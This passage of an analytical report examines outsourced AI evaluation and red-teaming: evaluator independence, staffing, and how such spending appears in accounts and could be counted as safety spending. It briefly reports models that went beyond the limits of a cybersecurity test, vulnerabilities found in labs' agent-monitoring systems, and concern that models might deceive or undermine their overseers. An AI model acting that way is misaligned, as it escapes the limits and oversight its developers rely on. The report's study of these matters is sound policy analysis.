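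His sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), looks for loopholes in AEF-1, the Forum's standard for outside evaluations. He invents an evaluator who used to run an AI company with his sister and gave her his shares when he left. Their father invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers like this one, and that it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

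The weaknesses Bak-Coleman found in a rulebook don't show that anyone softened an evaluation. Some evaluators and developers also take more precautions than he describes. METR rejects donations from developers' employees, and OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

His point about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator who depends on a company's permission may worry that a harsh report will end its access. Transluce is in this position because OpenAI decides whether to grant its requests for more access during the pilot, and the two have not settled the details of the 2027 assessment. No conflict-of-interest policy can remove that pressure while access is voluntary.

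So far, METR's published work suggests that the pressure hasn't silenced it. METR's *Updates* lists separate three-week exercises in 2026 in which testers found new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Both companies gave METR further access afterwards. NPR reports that another recent METR assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development led to calls for new regulation.

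Commercial ties raise a different concern. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role "seems a lot like" contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Helping to debug a training run is closer to product development than to an outside inspection, though it may well make a model safer. Accenture has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to sell businesses services based on Claude, which is hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition about other commercial business.

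### Whether evaluators can keep up

Better access doesn't help much if the tests are out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities that could speed up AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR had already said it needed much longer tasks, and each improvement in the models adds to the number it has to build.

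Hiring limits METR more than money does. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but Barnes described hiring excellent researchers and engineers as the central limit on its work and its monitoring of the industry, because AI companies were offering rapidly rising pay. More donations would help METR compete for staff, though the companies can raise their offers too. An evaluator who leaves for a developer also takes scarce expertise to a company METR is supposed to check.

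Reviews also take time. METR published its assessment of one part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on October 20 and of another part on November 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5.1 in the meantime. A review of a company's procedures can stay relevant longer than a test of one model, but it can't inform a launch that has already happened.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks there is a deeper problem than speed. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" or "auditing" developers, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could check. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor can check a company's books against existing accounting rules, while an AI evaluator often has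 to invent the rule, the test and the passing grade. Cotra therefore puts more weight on making the evidence public than on getting a trusted outsider to approve it. This also means that redactions do more harm in AI evaluation than they would in a field with established standards.

### The case for and against outsourcing

Companies outsource partly because none of them needs every kind of expert all year. Few of the specialists OpenAI recruited to test GPT-4 would have had enough to do as permanent staff. A contest can also bring in thousands of attackers for a month, who use methods that a small in-house team would be unlikely to think of.

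The argument for independent evaluators is stronger when the findings will influence people outside the company. A developer can judge its own staff's competence without an outsider's help, but a customer or regulator has little reason to take a company's word that its own tests went well. By this reasoning, it makes sense to outsource the assessments that outsiders rely on most, and it matters less who does the routine checks during training.

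One drawback of temporary work is that the developer loses knowledge when a contract ends. Someone who has spent months attacking a model knows which approaches nearly worked and which warnings turned out to mean nothing, and much of that never gets into a written finding, though the developer keeps the transcripts. Short engagements make this worse, because each new team has to learn the company's systems first. Transluce's six-week pilot includes the time it takes to get used to OpenAI's tools.

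Outsourcing also creates more places where security can fail. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of its outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its infrastructure, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer that sends a dangerous model to five organisations has to trust the security of all five, which is an argument for bringing evaluators on site.

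Outsourcing puts a human-data vendor between workers and the developer that benefits from their work. The developer can specify how many attacks it wants without deciding who pays for waiting time or counselling. It could write payment for both into the contract, as some clothing companies do with conditions in their suppliers' factories. That would raise the price of each finding, but a developer that wanted to report high safety spending would have little reason to object.

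The argument from independence weakens as an evaluator depends more on one client. A firm that earns most of its income from one developer can't easily publish something that would end the contract, even if its payment never formally depends on the result. Donations solve part of the problem for METR, but they probably can't pay for every test of every frontier model. If a levy on developers funded the tests and a public body chose the evaluators, the industry would still pay, but no company could use its money to reward a friendly tester. The public body would still need legal powers to guarantee access, since developers could otherwise refuse to let evaluators test their models.

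## How the costs appear in company accounts and outside estimates

Anyone setting a levy on developers, or checking whether one had met a spending target, would need to know what developers already spend on evaluation and red-teaming. Neither company accounts nor outsiders' counts of publications and staff have yet produced a reliable figure. Accountants split safety work across several cost categories, and the outside counts give little information about contractors.

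### Two ways to sort expenses

Companies can sort expenses by *nature* (what they bought, such as labour, computing power or rent) or by *function* (what they bought it for, such as research and development, sales, administration or serving customers).

Suppose a developer spends $1 million on testing whether a model can hack. It pays two evaluators $500,000, uses $200,000 of computing power and pays an outside firm $300,000. Accounts sorted by nature would split the $1 million among pay, compute and outside services. Accounts sorted by function would probably put all of it in research and development, together with the cost of training the model. A reader couldn't work out from either set of accounts how much the developer spent on testing.

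Sorting costs by function can also split safety work across several categories. Evaluators count as a research expense, but the staff who run a misuse filter on live conversations may count as a cost of serving customers. The lawyers who help write the safety framework are an administrative expense, and a video about the test results is a marketing expense.

### Anthropic's operating costs

Anthropic's prospectus gave outsiders their first detailed look at the finances of a leading specialist AI developer. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, so its operating costs were $16.979 billion. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $8.945 billion of that, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, and all other costs were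 $8.034 billion.

An amended filing on November 2 added results for the third quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic returned to an operating loss in that quarter. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) gives the growth rates for revenue and compute, which are enough to estimate the other costs for each quarter.

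| Billions of dollars, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| All other operating costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Evaluators' salaries and payments to red-teaming firms are presumably among the other operating costs. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion for the first half, which excludes pay in shares and some other charges. Those charges total about $2.3 billion, the difference between the adjusted profit and the $693 million loss. If none of them were in the compute line, about $5.7 billion of the other operating costs remains for cash salaries, contractors, marketing, offices and so on.

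These figures don't show whether the prospectus gives separate amounts for safety, evaluation or contractors. EconoTimes itemises only compute among the operating costs, but this is weak evidence that the filing does the same, since a reporter covering an $80.7 billion net loss has little reason to look for spending on red-teamers. Anthropic can't have spent more on safety staff and contractors than the published totals, but those are in the billions of dollars, so the limit is too high to be much use.

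The "other expense" line in Anthropic's accounts could mislead someone looking for these costs. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, that $8.8 billion of it comes from changes in the estimated value of Anthropic's agreements with investors. Anthropic recorded another $72.4 billion because its rising valuation made its convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, worth more. Neither amount is a cost of running the company, so anyone calculating safety spending as a share of total expenses should leave both out.

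### What the compute line can and cannot show

The compute line is hard to use because it appears to cover both building models and running them for customers. According to Parekh's figures, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, which would be hard to explain if the line covered only running models for customers.

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute during one week in July. If that share also held for the first half of the year, the dollar cost would depend on how much of the published compute total went to research and development. Safety compute would have cost about $161 million if research and development made up 30% of the total, and about $376 million if it made up 70%.

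Ordinary evaluations would be hard to notice in a compute expense this large. A developer could run AISI's 71 hacking challenges a thousand times, with five attempts at each challenge per run, for about $3.55 million, or 0.04% of Anthropic's compute expense for the half-year. Automated red-teaming can use much more compute, but even a project on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-Red would appear in the accounts only as additional compute expense.

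Anthropic is also changing how it pays for computers, which will make comparisons between years harder. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that the company used to buy computing mainly as a service and record the cost as the capacity became available. It now leases more equipment directly, including $161 billion in five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and spreads those costs over time. Running the same evaluation on leased equipment could therefore produce a different expense in a different year. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) puts the company's total compute commitments at $895.4 billion.

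Strauss and O'Reilly want Anthropic to disclose how many tokens its models process and what each token costs, using a definition that every developer shares. They compare this to oil companies, which must report their output and average production cost per barrel. The disclosure is meant for investors, but a standard cost per token would also help anyone estimating the cost of safety work, because evaluators usually know how many tokens a test used. That estimate would still leave out the cost of the work that went into designing the test.

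### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published more useful information about research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses their filings to separate compute for research and development from other costs. MiniMax spent $141 million on this compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025.

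MiniMax rents all its research computing from cloud companies, so its figure covers the full cost. Z.ai's figure covers only what it paid outside suppliers for compute. The company also owns and leases some equipment, so its true cost was somewhat higher.

Denain and Wu wanted to know how much of this money went to final training runs, the ones that produce the models a company releases. The filings don't give that amount, so they estimated it from the number of arithmetic operations needed to train each model:

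cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed here is the maximum number of operations per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed the developer achieves. Suppose a model needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Denain and Wu assume chips that can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 25% utilisation, training on these chips would take about 3.4 million chip-hours and cost $6.7 million at $2 an hour.

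Final training runs took an estimated 22.6% of MiniMax's research compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's, with wide uncertainty around both figures. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the share at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, or roughly $500 million of $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research, and would also include evaluation runs.

Outsiders can often estimate the computing needed to train a published model from its size and the amount of training data, but this method wouldn't work for evaluation. To estimate the cost of testing a model, they would need to know how many tests the developer ran, how many attempts each test allowed and how long the attempts lasted. System cards sometimes give some of this information for the tests they describe, but they leave out most failed experiments and abandoned scaffolds.

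The Hong Kong filings show that a developer can report one type of cost for one function, in this case compute for research, which is more informative than a single compute figure for the whole company. But a breakdown of compute does not include the cost of human red-teamers. Denain and Wu were studying training, so their analysis does not show what either company spent on safety or contractors.

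### What US accounting rules require

The main US standard on research costs is ASC 730, from the Financial Accounting Standards Board. A company's research and development expense under this standard includes work that other organisations do on its behalf. If a developer pays a specialist firm to research new ways of attacking a model, the developer reports the fee as research and development expense. The specialist firm doesn't report the project as its own research and development, because it did the work for a client under contract.

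ASC 730 classifies testing a prototype, or comparing possible designs for a new product, as research and development. It excludes quality control during commercial production, routine product testing, and routine efforts to improve an existing product.

These rules date from the 1970s and work best for a factory, where engineers finish a design before production starts. An AI developer may keep changing a model long after launch. Attacking an unreleased model looks like research and development, while rerunning last year's attacks on a model already in use looks more like quality control. If the developer finds a new attack during a routine check and uses it to train the next model, the later work is research and development again. Two developers could reasonably record similar work under different categories in their accounts.

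ASC 730 requires a company to disclose its total research and development expense, even if its income statement groups expenses by type, such as wages and rent. The company doesn't have to break that total down by subject, so an AI developer need not report how much it spent on safety.

A newer rule, ASU 2024-03, will require more detail in annual reports for financial years that begin after December 15, 2026. For most public companies, the first will be the 2027 report, published in early 2028. Companies will have to show in the notes how much of each main expense line is employee pay, depreciation, amortisation of intangible assets and purchases of inventory. They will have to describe the rest in words, but won't have to give an amount for each item.

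This will make it a little easier to estimate spending on contractors. Suppose a developer reports $3 billion of research and development, including $1.2 billion in pay and $300 million in depreciation. It could have spent at most the remaining $1.5 billion on research contractors. But if the developer rents its computers, most of that remainder is probably compute, and a $10 million red-teaming contract would be less than 1% of it.

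Two other rules could in principle lead a company to report its safety spending. Public companies in the US must disclose, for each business segment, the significant expenses that they regularly report to their top decision-maker. If a chief executive received a monthly total for safety and the amount was significant, the company might have to publish it. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its stated benefit. Anthropic defines its benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. Its board could choose safety spending as one measure of progress, though the law doesn't require it to.

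There is precedent for requiring companies to report costs by purpose. Under US securities rules, companies must already estimate their capital spending on environmental control facilities when the amount is material, wherever it falls in the accounts. A similar rule for AI safety would first have to define AI safety, which is much harder than defining pollution controls such as filters on factory chimneys.

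### How statisticians separate inside and outside research

Governments have had to decide how to count outsourced research for decades, because they want to know how much a whole country spends on research. Most follow the *Frascati Manual*, the OECD's guide to research statistics. The manual distinguishes *intramural* research, which an organisation does itself, from *extramural* research, which it pays others to do.

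Statisticians calculate the national total by adding up only intramural spending. If a developer pays a testing firm $6 million for research, and the firm spends $5 million doing it, the developer reports $6 million of extramural funding and the firm reports $5 million of intramural spending. Only the $5 million goes into the total. Under the manual, whoever does the research also reports where the money came from, so a grant from AISI to a nonprofit appears once, as research by the nonprofit with government funding.

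The boundary between intramural and extramural research depends on how people work as well as on who employs them. A self-employed expert who works on a developer's own project, under the developer's direction, can count as external personnel on intramural research. If the same expert did similar work through a testing firm, on a project the firm manages, that work would be part of the developer's extramural research. A change of contract can therefore move the cost from one category to the other.

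To qualify as research under the manual, the work must also be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and possible for others to transfer or reproduce. A search for a new kind of jailbreak could meet all five conditions, but running an established test on one more model probably couldn't. Similarly, in medicine, the manual generally treats the first three phases of clinical trials as research and development, but includes trials after a drug's approval only if they lead to a further scientific or technological advance.

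These statistics are a good model for avoiding double counting, but they can't be used to study a particular company because statistical agencies normally keep each firm's answers confidential. The manual also has no category for AI safety.

### Following one invoice

Suppose a human-data vendor does $10 million of work for a developer in one quarter. The developer pays $6 million for workers to attack an unreleased model and $4 million for them to write and rate ordinary training examples. If the vendor sends one invoice for "AI data services", the invoice doesn't show how much was spent on each.

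The vendor's project manager can easily tell the jobs apart because workers record their hours by task. The manager at the developer who ordered the work probably knows the split too. But the developer's accounts department needs only a supplier, an amount, a budget and an account code. It charges the invoice to the model-training team's budget under "outside data services", so the accounts don't list the $6 million separately.

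| Record | How the $10 million appears | Can a reader see the $6 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's timesheets | Separate hours for attacks and for training data | Yes, but they are private |
| Developer's ledger | One payment for outside data services | Only if someone added a separate code |
| Accounts sorted by nature | Part of outside services or other costs | No |
| Accounts sorted by function | Part of research and development | No |
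| Notes under ASU 2024-03 | Part of what remains after pay, depreciation and similar items | No |
| Answer to a research survey | Extramural research, purchased services or neither, depending on the work | No |
| Vendor's own accounts | Part of its revenue | No |

The developer could fix this by asking for two lines on the invoice and using two account codes. Otherwise, an outsider who learned about the payment would have to guess how much of it went to safety. Counting all of it would overstate safety spending by two-thirds, and counting none would miss $6 million. An even split gives $5 million, which is closer only because of the numbers chosen for this example.

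The expense may also appear in the developer's accounts the year after the vendor announces the contract. If the developer makes a nonrefundable payment in December for research that the vendor will do in March, it records an asset in December and an expense in March.

Red-teaming costs may not be cleanly separable from training costs, because one successful attack can serve as both a red-teaming finding and a training example. The vendor's timesheet would show which job the worker was given, but not how the developer eventually used the result.

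### Costs that developers never bear

Some testing of a developer's models doesn't appear in its accounts because somebody else paid for it. Taxpayers fund AISI's tests, for example, and donors fund most of METR's. A total for dangerous capability evaluation built from developers' accounts would leave this spending out.

A single project can also have several funders. In Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, the researchers' salaries appear in a nonprofit's accounts, while the cost of computing is included in OpenAI's much larger compute bill, where it is hard to identify. Something similar happens with the free tokens that developers give METR. A developer might value them at the price customers pay, but its own cost is only that of running the model, which may be much less.

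Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss included a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. Anthropic's employees have supported safety nonprofits such as Transluce. If any of the matched donations went to groups that test AI models, Anthropic indirectly helped pay for testing but recorded the cost as charity. There is no public breakdown of where the $2 billion will go, and much of it may have nothing to do with AI.

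These costs matter most when comparing companies. A developer whose models AISI and METR test thoroughly may spend less on its own evaluations than one whose models they don't test, without doing a worse job. Adding the cost of outside testing to the developer's total would better show how closely its models had been examined, but would overstate the developer's own spending.

### Counting publications

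Because the accounts contain so little information, some people have looked for substitutes. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), Lennart Finke measured what share of three companies' published research was about safety. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index, which starts in 2023.

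Finke gave the titles to a language model, Gemini Flash 3, and asked how likely each publication was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the safety probability, so that every publication counted as either safety or not safety. He then fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety publications had changed over time.

The results surprised Finke. OpenAI's share was rising and seemed better than the company's reputation, DeepMind's was improving slightly, and Anthropic's showed a "very robust downwards trend". He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI. But his 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the ranking was less certain than the trends.

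He acknowledged that the count gave every publication the same weight, regardless of how much work it took. He also noted that a front-page blog post is not equivalent to an entry in a paper index, and that OpenAI seemed to have a higher bar for blog posts than Anthropic. He suggested using preprints, weighted by the number of authors, and thought Anthropic's share might have fallen simply because its product teams had started to publish more.

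Commenters raised two more serious objections. The first was that Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate alignment site, which Finke hadn't searched. Suppose 30 of the 86 posts he found were about safety, or 35%. If he had missed another 40 posts, all about safety, the true share would be 56%. If Anthropic also used the separate site more in later years, that alone could produce a downward trend. Finke accepted the point and said he would probably have to make a second version.

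The second objection was that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. They do publish safety work and scientific projects that have little to do with their main products, and DeepMind has many such projects. A commenter argued that the important question was how much of a company's work on frontier language models went to safety, which no one could answer from public data. Finke had expected companies to publish successful capability research after perhaps six months, but the commenter replied that this rarely happens.

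This second problem is harder to fix, because a better search can find missing blog posts but not research that a company keeps secret. A developer could even raise safety's share of its published research by publishing less about capabilities, without changing what anyone worked on.

Titles are also a poor guide to evaluation work. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported a project by OpenAI's Preparedness team, but a model given only the title could reasonably class it as capability research. Rounding adds further error to the count when titles are borderline. If a model gives each of ten titles a 40% chance of being about safety, the best estimate is that four are, but Finke's method would count none.

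The method misses nearly all contract work. The $6 million of red-teaming in the example might result in one paragraph in a system card and no separate publication. A paper published by the vendor would appear on the vendor's own website. A short essay by one employee, however, would count as a full unit of safety research.

### Counting people

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) suggests that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Based on what she calls a "rough estimate" of the companies' staffing, their spending on safety roles looks negligible next to what they spend on making their systems more powerful.

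A large plane on that route carries about 300 people, so her image implies a few hundred at most. This estimate is a useful correction, because companies' frequent statements about safety can suggest a larger number. A headcount is also easier to understand than a share of publications, because a person's working time costs roughly the same whether or not it leads to a paper.

But staff numbers are a poor guide to safety's share of spending unless one also knows how much compute each group uses, because most of developers' costs are not wages. Compute alone made up more than half of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026. If safety researchers use less compute per person than the people training models, comparing staff numbers would make safety's share look too large. An automated project like GPT-Red would make it look too small, since it needs few people and a great deal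 of compute.

Job titles also make safety work hard to count. A software engineer may spend half their time on a misuse filter and the other half making it faster. An evaluator may write tests that the product team also uses. Counting only people with "safety" in their titles would include none of the engineer's time and all of the evaluator's.

Contractors are missing from the headcount again, because a vendor's workers aren't on the developer's staff. If the vendor in the example charges $60 an hour for red-teaming, $6 million buys 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working full-time for a year, but the developer's headcount would stay the same. Bringing the work in-house would add about 50 people to its safety staff without necessarily adding any safety work, and a company that outsourced more would appear to care less about safety. Unpaid or occasional testers, such as contestants in a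 public competition, would be even harder to count.

A survey could solve part of this problem by asking each company for the hours that employees and contractors spent on a fixed list of tasks. But the companies would have to answer, and the answers would still leave out compute.

### Hidden or only combined with other costs

If a developer's accounts don't show what it spends on evaluations and red-teaming, that doesn't necessarily mean it is hiding the amount. The company may only have aggregated the cost, which means adding it to similar ones, as companies do with almost all costs. A cost is hidden if the company knows the amount and takes some step to stop readers finding it, such as asking a vendor to merge two invoices or moving a payment to a misleading budget. New account codes would fix the problem of aggregation, but hiding a cost might call for an investigation.

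The public evidence supports the explanation that safety costs are folded into larger totals. Accounting rules generally don't require companies to report a safety total, and most of the individual sums are tiny by these companies' standards. A $10 million invoice would be 0.06% of Anthropic's operating costs for the first half of 2026, far too little to need its own line. Anthropic also leaves out much larger sums. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that it doesn't disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually, although more than 40% of its revenue comes through their marketplaces. It is therefore unlikely to have singled out its red-teaming contracts for secrecy.

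Anthropic also published its 6% estimate, though it was not especially flattering. That is some evidence against concealment, and it shows that a developer can produce such a figure when it wants to.

Companies have reasons to be vague about safety spending. Investors may see a large safety budget as money that could have gone into products, while regulators and campaigners may see a small one as negligence. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic played down its willingness to pay for safety, it would have little reason to volunteer a large total in its prospectus. But a motive doesn't show what Anthropic did, and choosing not to compile a total wouldn't amount to disguising it.

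This conclusion could change, because the contracts and ledgers that would reveal deliberate concealment are private. The most useful question for a regulator or journalist to ask a developer is whether its ledger has a code for red-teaming and evaluation. If it does, the company could produce a total within a day, so refusing to publish the figure would be deliberate. Without such a code, the company's own managers probably don't know how much it spends on this work.

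## Rules for counting the work, and what each does to the total

Even with perfect spending records, a developer would still have to decide how much of its evaluation and red-teaming to count as safety spending. It could count all of it, none of it, only the work that led to a safeguard, or a fixed fraction. It could also report this work as a separate category and let readers decide.

No AI developer or regulator seems to have formally adopted any of these rules. But statisticians, aid donors and factory managers have had to solve similar problems, and some of their solutions have gone badly wrong.

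### One developer, five totals

Suppose a developer has a research budget of $10,000 million a year, which includes the following hypothetical amounts.

| Type of work | Spending ($ million) | Part that led to a safeguard ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Other safety research, such as interpretability | 300 | Not relevant, because every rule counts it |
| In-house evaluations | 120 | 70 |
| In-house red-teaming | 60 | 60 |
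| Outside red-teaming | 140 | 70 |

Evaluations and red-teaming together cost $320 million, and $200 million of that led to a safeguard. If *S* is other safety research, *M* is evaluation and red-teaming, *B* is the research budget, and *w* is the fraction of *M* that counts, then:

safety share = (*S* + *wM*) / *B*

The weight *w* is 1 if all the work counts and 0 if none does. Counting only the work that led to a safeguard has the same effect here as setting *w* to 200/320, or 0.625, but that fraction would change every year with the results.

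| Rule | Safety spending ($ million) | Safety share | Share if the outside contracts are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all of it | 620 | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| Count none of it | 300 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Count work that led to a safeguard | 500 | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| Count half of it | 460 | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Report measurement separately | 300, plus 320 of measurement | 3.0%, plus 3.2% measurement | 3.0%, plus 1.8% measurement |

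The choice of rule can double the developer's safety share, but whether that matters depends on the target. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors want developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. For this developer, that would be about $3,333 million, and it would be at least $2,700 million short under any of the rules.

AI Futures Project suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% of compute for safety research and later raising it to about 25%. If a regulator applied the lower figure, 5%, to research spending instead of compute, this developer would pass easily if all the work counted and just pass if only the work that led to a safeguard counted. It would fail if half or none of the work counted.

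Leaving out outside contracts can matter as much as the choice of rule. A company that counts everything its own staff do but omits contractors reports 4.8%, less than the 5.0% it would report under the stricter rule with contractors included. A company can easily make this omission by accident, as the vendor's $10 million invoice showed.

The safety share also depends on which total a company divides by. In the baseline case of Gan's model, a developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Safety gets 5% of all compute but about 9% of research compute (5/55). A company could nearly double its reported safety share by dividing by research compute instead of all compute, without changing how it uses any of it.

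### Counting all of it

Environmental statistics offer the best precedent for counting everything. The *Classification of Environmental Purposes* (2024), which Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, prepared for the UN Statistical Commission, gives monitoring of environmental quality as an example of environmental protection. By this standard, a factory that measures its own exhaust gases is doing environmental protection, even though measuring doesn't remove any pollution.

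Eurostat classifies work by its purpose, which it judges mainly from the work's technical nature (its inputs, process and output). It does so because motives are hard to observe and proving effects can require a lot of extra research. By the same logic, a test of whether a model can help someone make a virus would count regardless of why the company ran it or what managers did with the result.

A developer that can count every test has no reason to avoid the ones that might find nothing. It also doesn't have to work out which of several tests persuaded managers to add a safeguard. These advantages matter especially for tests of rare but severe dangers, where most results will probably be reassuring.

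It is hard to decide which tests belong in the total. Statistics Denmark's version of an older environmental classification counts air pollution monitoring but not weather stations, although both measure the air. A similar classification for AI might include a virology evaluation and exclude a general maths benchmark. Coding benchmarks would be much harder to classify, because OpenAI's safety team has used one to look for dangerous autonomy, and product teams across the industry have used the same one to compare models.

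The environmental comparison fails here because the tasks, graders and failure records from an AI evaluation can help make a model more capable, whereas a sensor on a chimney doesn't help a factory make more of its product. Eurostat's method deliberately ignores harmful side effects, so a wind farm counts as environmental even if it is noisy or harms wildlife. That seems reasonable for a wind farm, but less so for an evaluation if its main side effect is to increase the capabilities the evaluators were worried about.

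A developer could exploit the rule by relabelling ordinary product tests. If it moved $100 million of coding tests into its evaluation budget, its safety share would rise from 6.2% to 7.2% without any change in the work. It could also raise the share by running the same tests many more times. Evaluators can nearly always justify another thousand attempts, since more attempts may reveal more ability, and an outsider would struggle to tell when the extra runs had stopped being useful.

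AI Futures Project proposes a way to discourage companies from labelling capability research as safety work. It expects most research to mix the two, so it would have auditors check whether the company had published the code and results instead of trying to classify the research. A company that mislabelled capability research would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

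The proposal's publication requirement would work better for interpretability than for dangerous capability evaluations. Publishing an evaluation's tasks lets them leak into training data, and publishing a successful attack may help criminals. The proposal allows some exceptions for code and lets researchers ask auditors for further redactions, but evaluators would need so many exceptions and redactions that the requirement might not deter much.

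### Counting none of it

Some people doubt that this work is safety work. In the forum discussion *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?*, one participant was hesitant even about dangerous capability evaluations. The discussion also includes a possible counterargument, that developers already have plenty of private benchmarks, so a public one mostly helps everyone else follow their progress.

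Ren and colleagues come closest to providing a principle for the strict rule. They argue that safety research should make models safer "beyond the standard development trajectory", meaning safer than they would become anyway as they improve. A test doesn't make a model safer until somebody acts on the result, so a very literal reader could exclude all testing. Ren and colleagues don't propose this, and it would be an odd conclusion to draw from a paper that is itself a study of measurement.

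The strict rule gives a useful minimum, because the hypothetical developer's 3.0% includes no product tests or training data. If two companies define red-teaming differently, leaving it out may also make the comparison fairer.

But the strict rule gives a developer that tests thoroughly and acts on what it finds no more credit than one that doesn't test. It would exclude the evaluations that led Anthropic to prepare stronger protections in time for Claude Opus 4, and the alignment tests that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It would count a safeguard but not the work of finding out whether the model needed one, although the safeguard's value often depends on that information.

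A worse incentive is that the invented developer could look slightly more committed to safety by ending its tests. If it stopped all its evaluations and red-teaming and saved the $320 million, its research budget would fall to $9,680 million, and the remaining $300 million of safety research would be 3.1% of the total.

A company that wanted to keep testing could relabel its evaluations as "alignment science" and add their $120 million to other safety research, which would raise its share from 3.0% to 4.2%. It could also have interpretability researchers run the tests as part of their own projects. Some of this relabeling would be honest, because studying how a model behaves and testing it for danger can be the same activity. An auditor would have trouble telling the honest cases from the dishonest ones.

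### Counting only work that led to a safeguard

This rule is attractive because it connects spending to a change that could reduce risk. For the invented developer, it excludes $50 million of in-house evaluations and $70 million of outside red-teaming, which leaves a safety share of 5.0%.

To apply the rule, a company would need to record for each project what the test found, what the company changed, and whether the change worked. Some cases are easy, such as OpenAI's one-day fix after US government testers hijacked ChatGPT Agent. Bowen and colleagues want companies to publish results from before and after mitigation, which would help an accountant confirm that a safeguard had made a difference.

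The biggest problem with this rule is that evaluations with reassuring results don't count. Two developers might each spend $50 million on equally good biology evaluations. One finds that its model is dangerous and adds a filter, while the other finds that its model is harmless and correctly leaves it alone. Only the first can count its $50 million, so the company with the more dangerous model reports the higher safety share.

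The total also depends on when the work is counted. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 3.7 produced a benefit only with Opus 4, so anyone counting between the two releases would have recorded none. Letting the company revise old figures would make the total more accurate, but readers would have to wait longer for it and the company would have more chances to improve its record after the fact.

A safeguard added after a test may not have been added because of it. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) describes a similar problem with "greening" payments, which the EU gave farmers for environmentally friendly practices and counted as climate spending. The requirements largely matched what farmers were already doing, and studies found changes in practice on only 2–5% of farmland. A developer that always adds a weapons filter could likewise run an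 evaluation, add the usual filter, and claim that the evaluation led to it.

The easiest way to game the rule is to make sure every test leads to some change, however small. After a year of testing, the invented developer could add a paragraph to its usage policy and cite all its remaining evaluations and red-teaming as the reason. Its safety share would rise from 5.0% to 6.2%. Requiring a successful retest would stop the most blatant cases, since a policy paragraph is unlikely to make a jailbreak fail.

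A retest wouldn't correct the bias in what developers choose to study. They would have a reason to look for familiar jailbreaks, which they know how to fix, and to avoid expensive studies of whether a model might deceive its overseers, because they may have no ready solution if the result is worrying.

### Giving mixed work partial weight

If a project serves both safety and product development, counting all of it as safety work seems too generous, but leaving it out seems too harsh. Foreign aid donors face the same problem. For example, a government may pay to rebuild a port mainly for trade but raise the walls because the sea is rising. It must then decide how much of the cost to count as climate aid.

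Donors have used the Rio markers for more than twenty years. OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026) sets out three scores. Climate is a "principal" objective if the donor wouldn't have funded the project without it. It is a "significant" objective if the project has other main aims but the donor designed or adjusted it to help with climate too. Any other project the donor has assessed is "not targeted".

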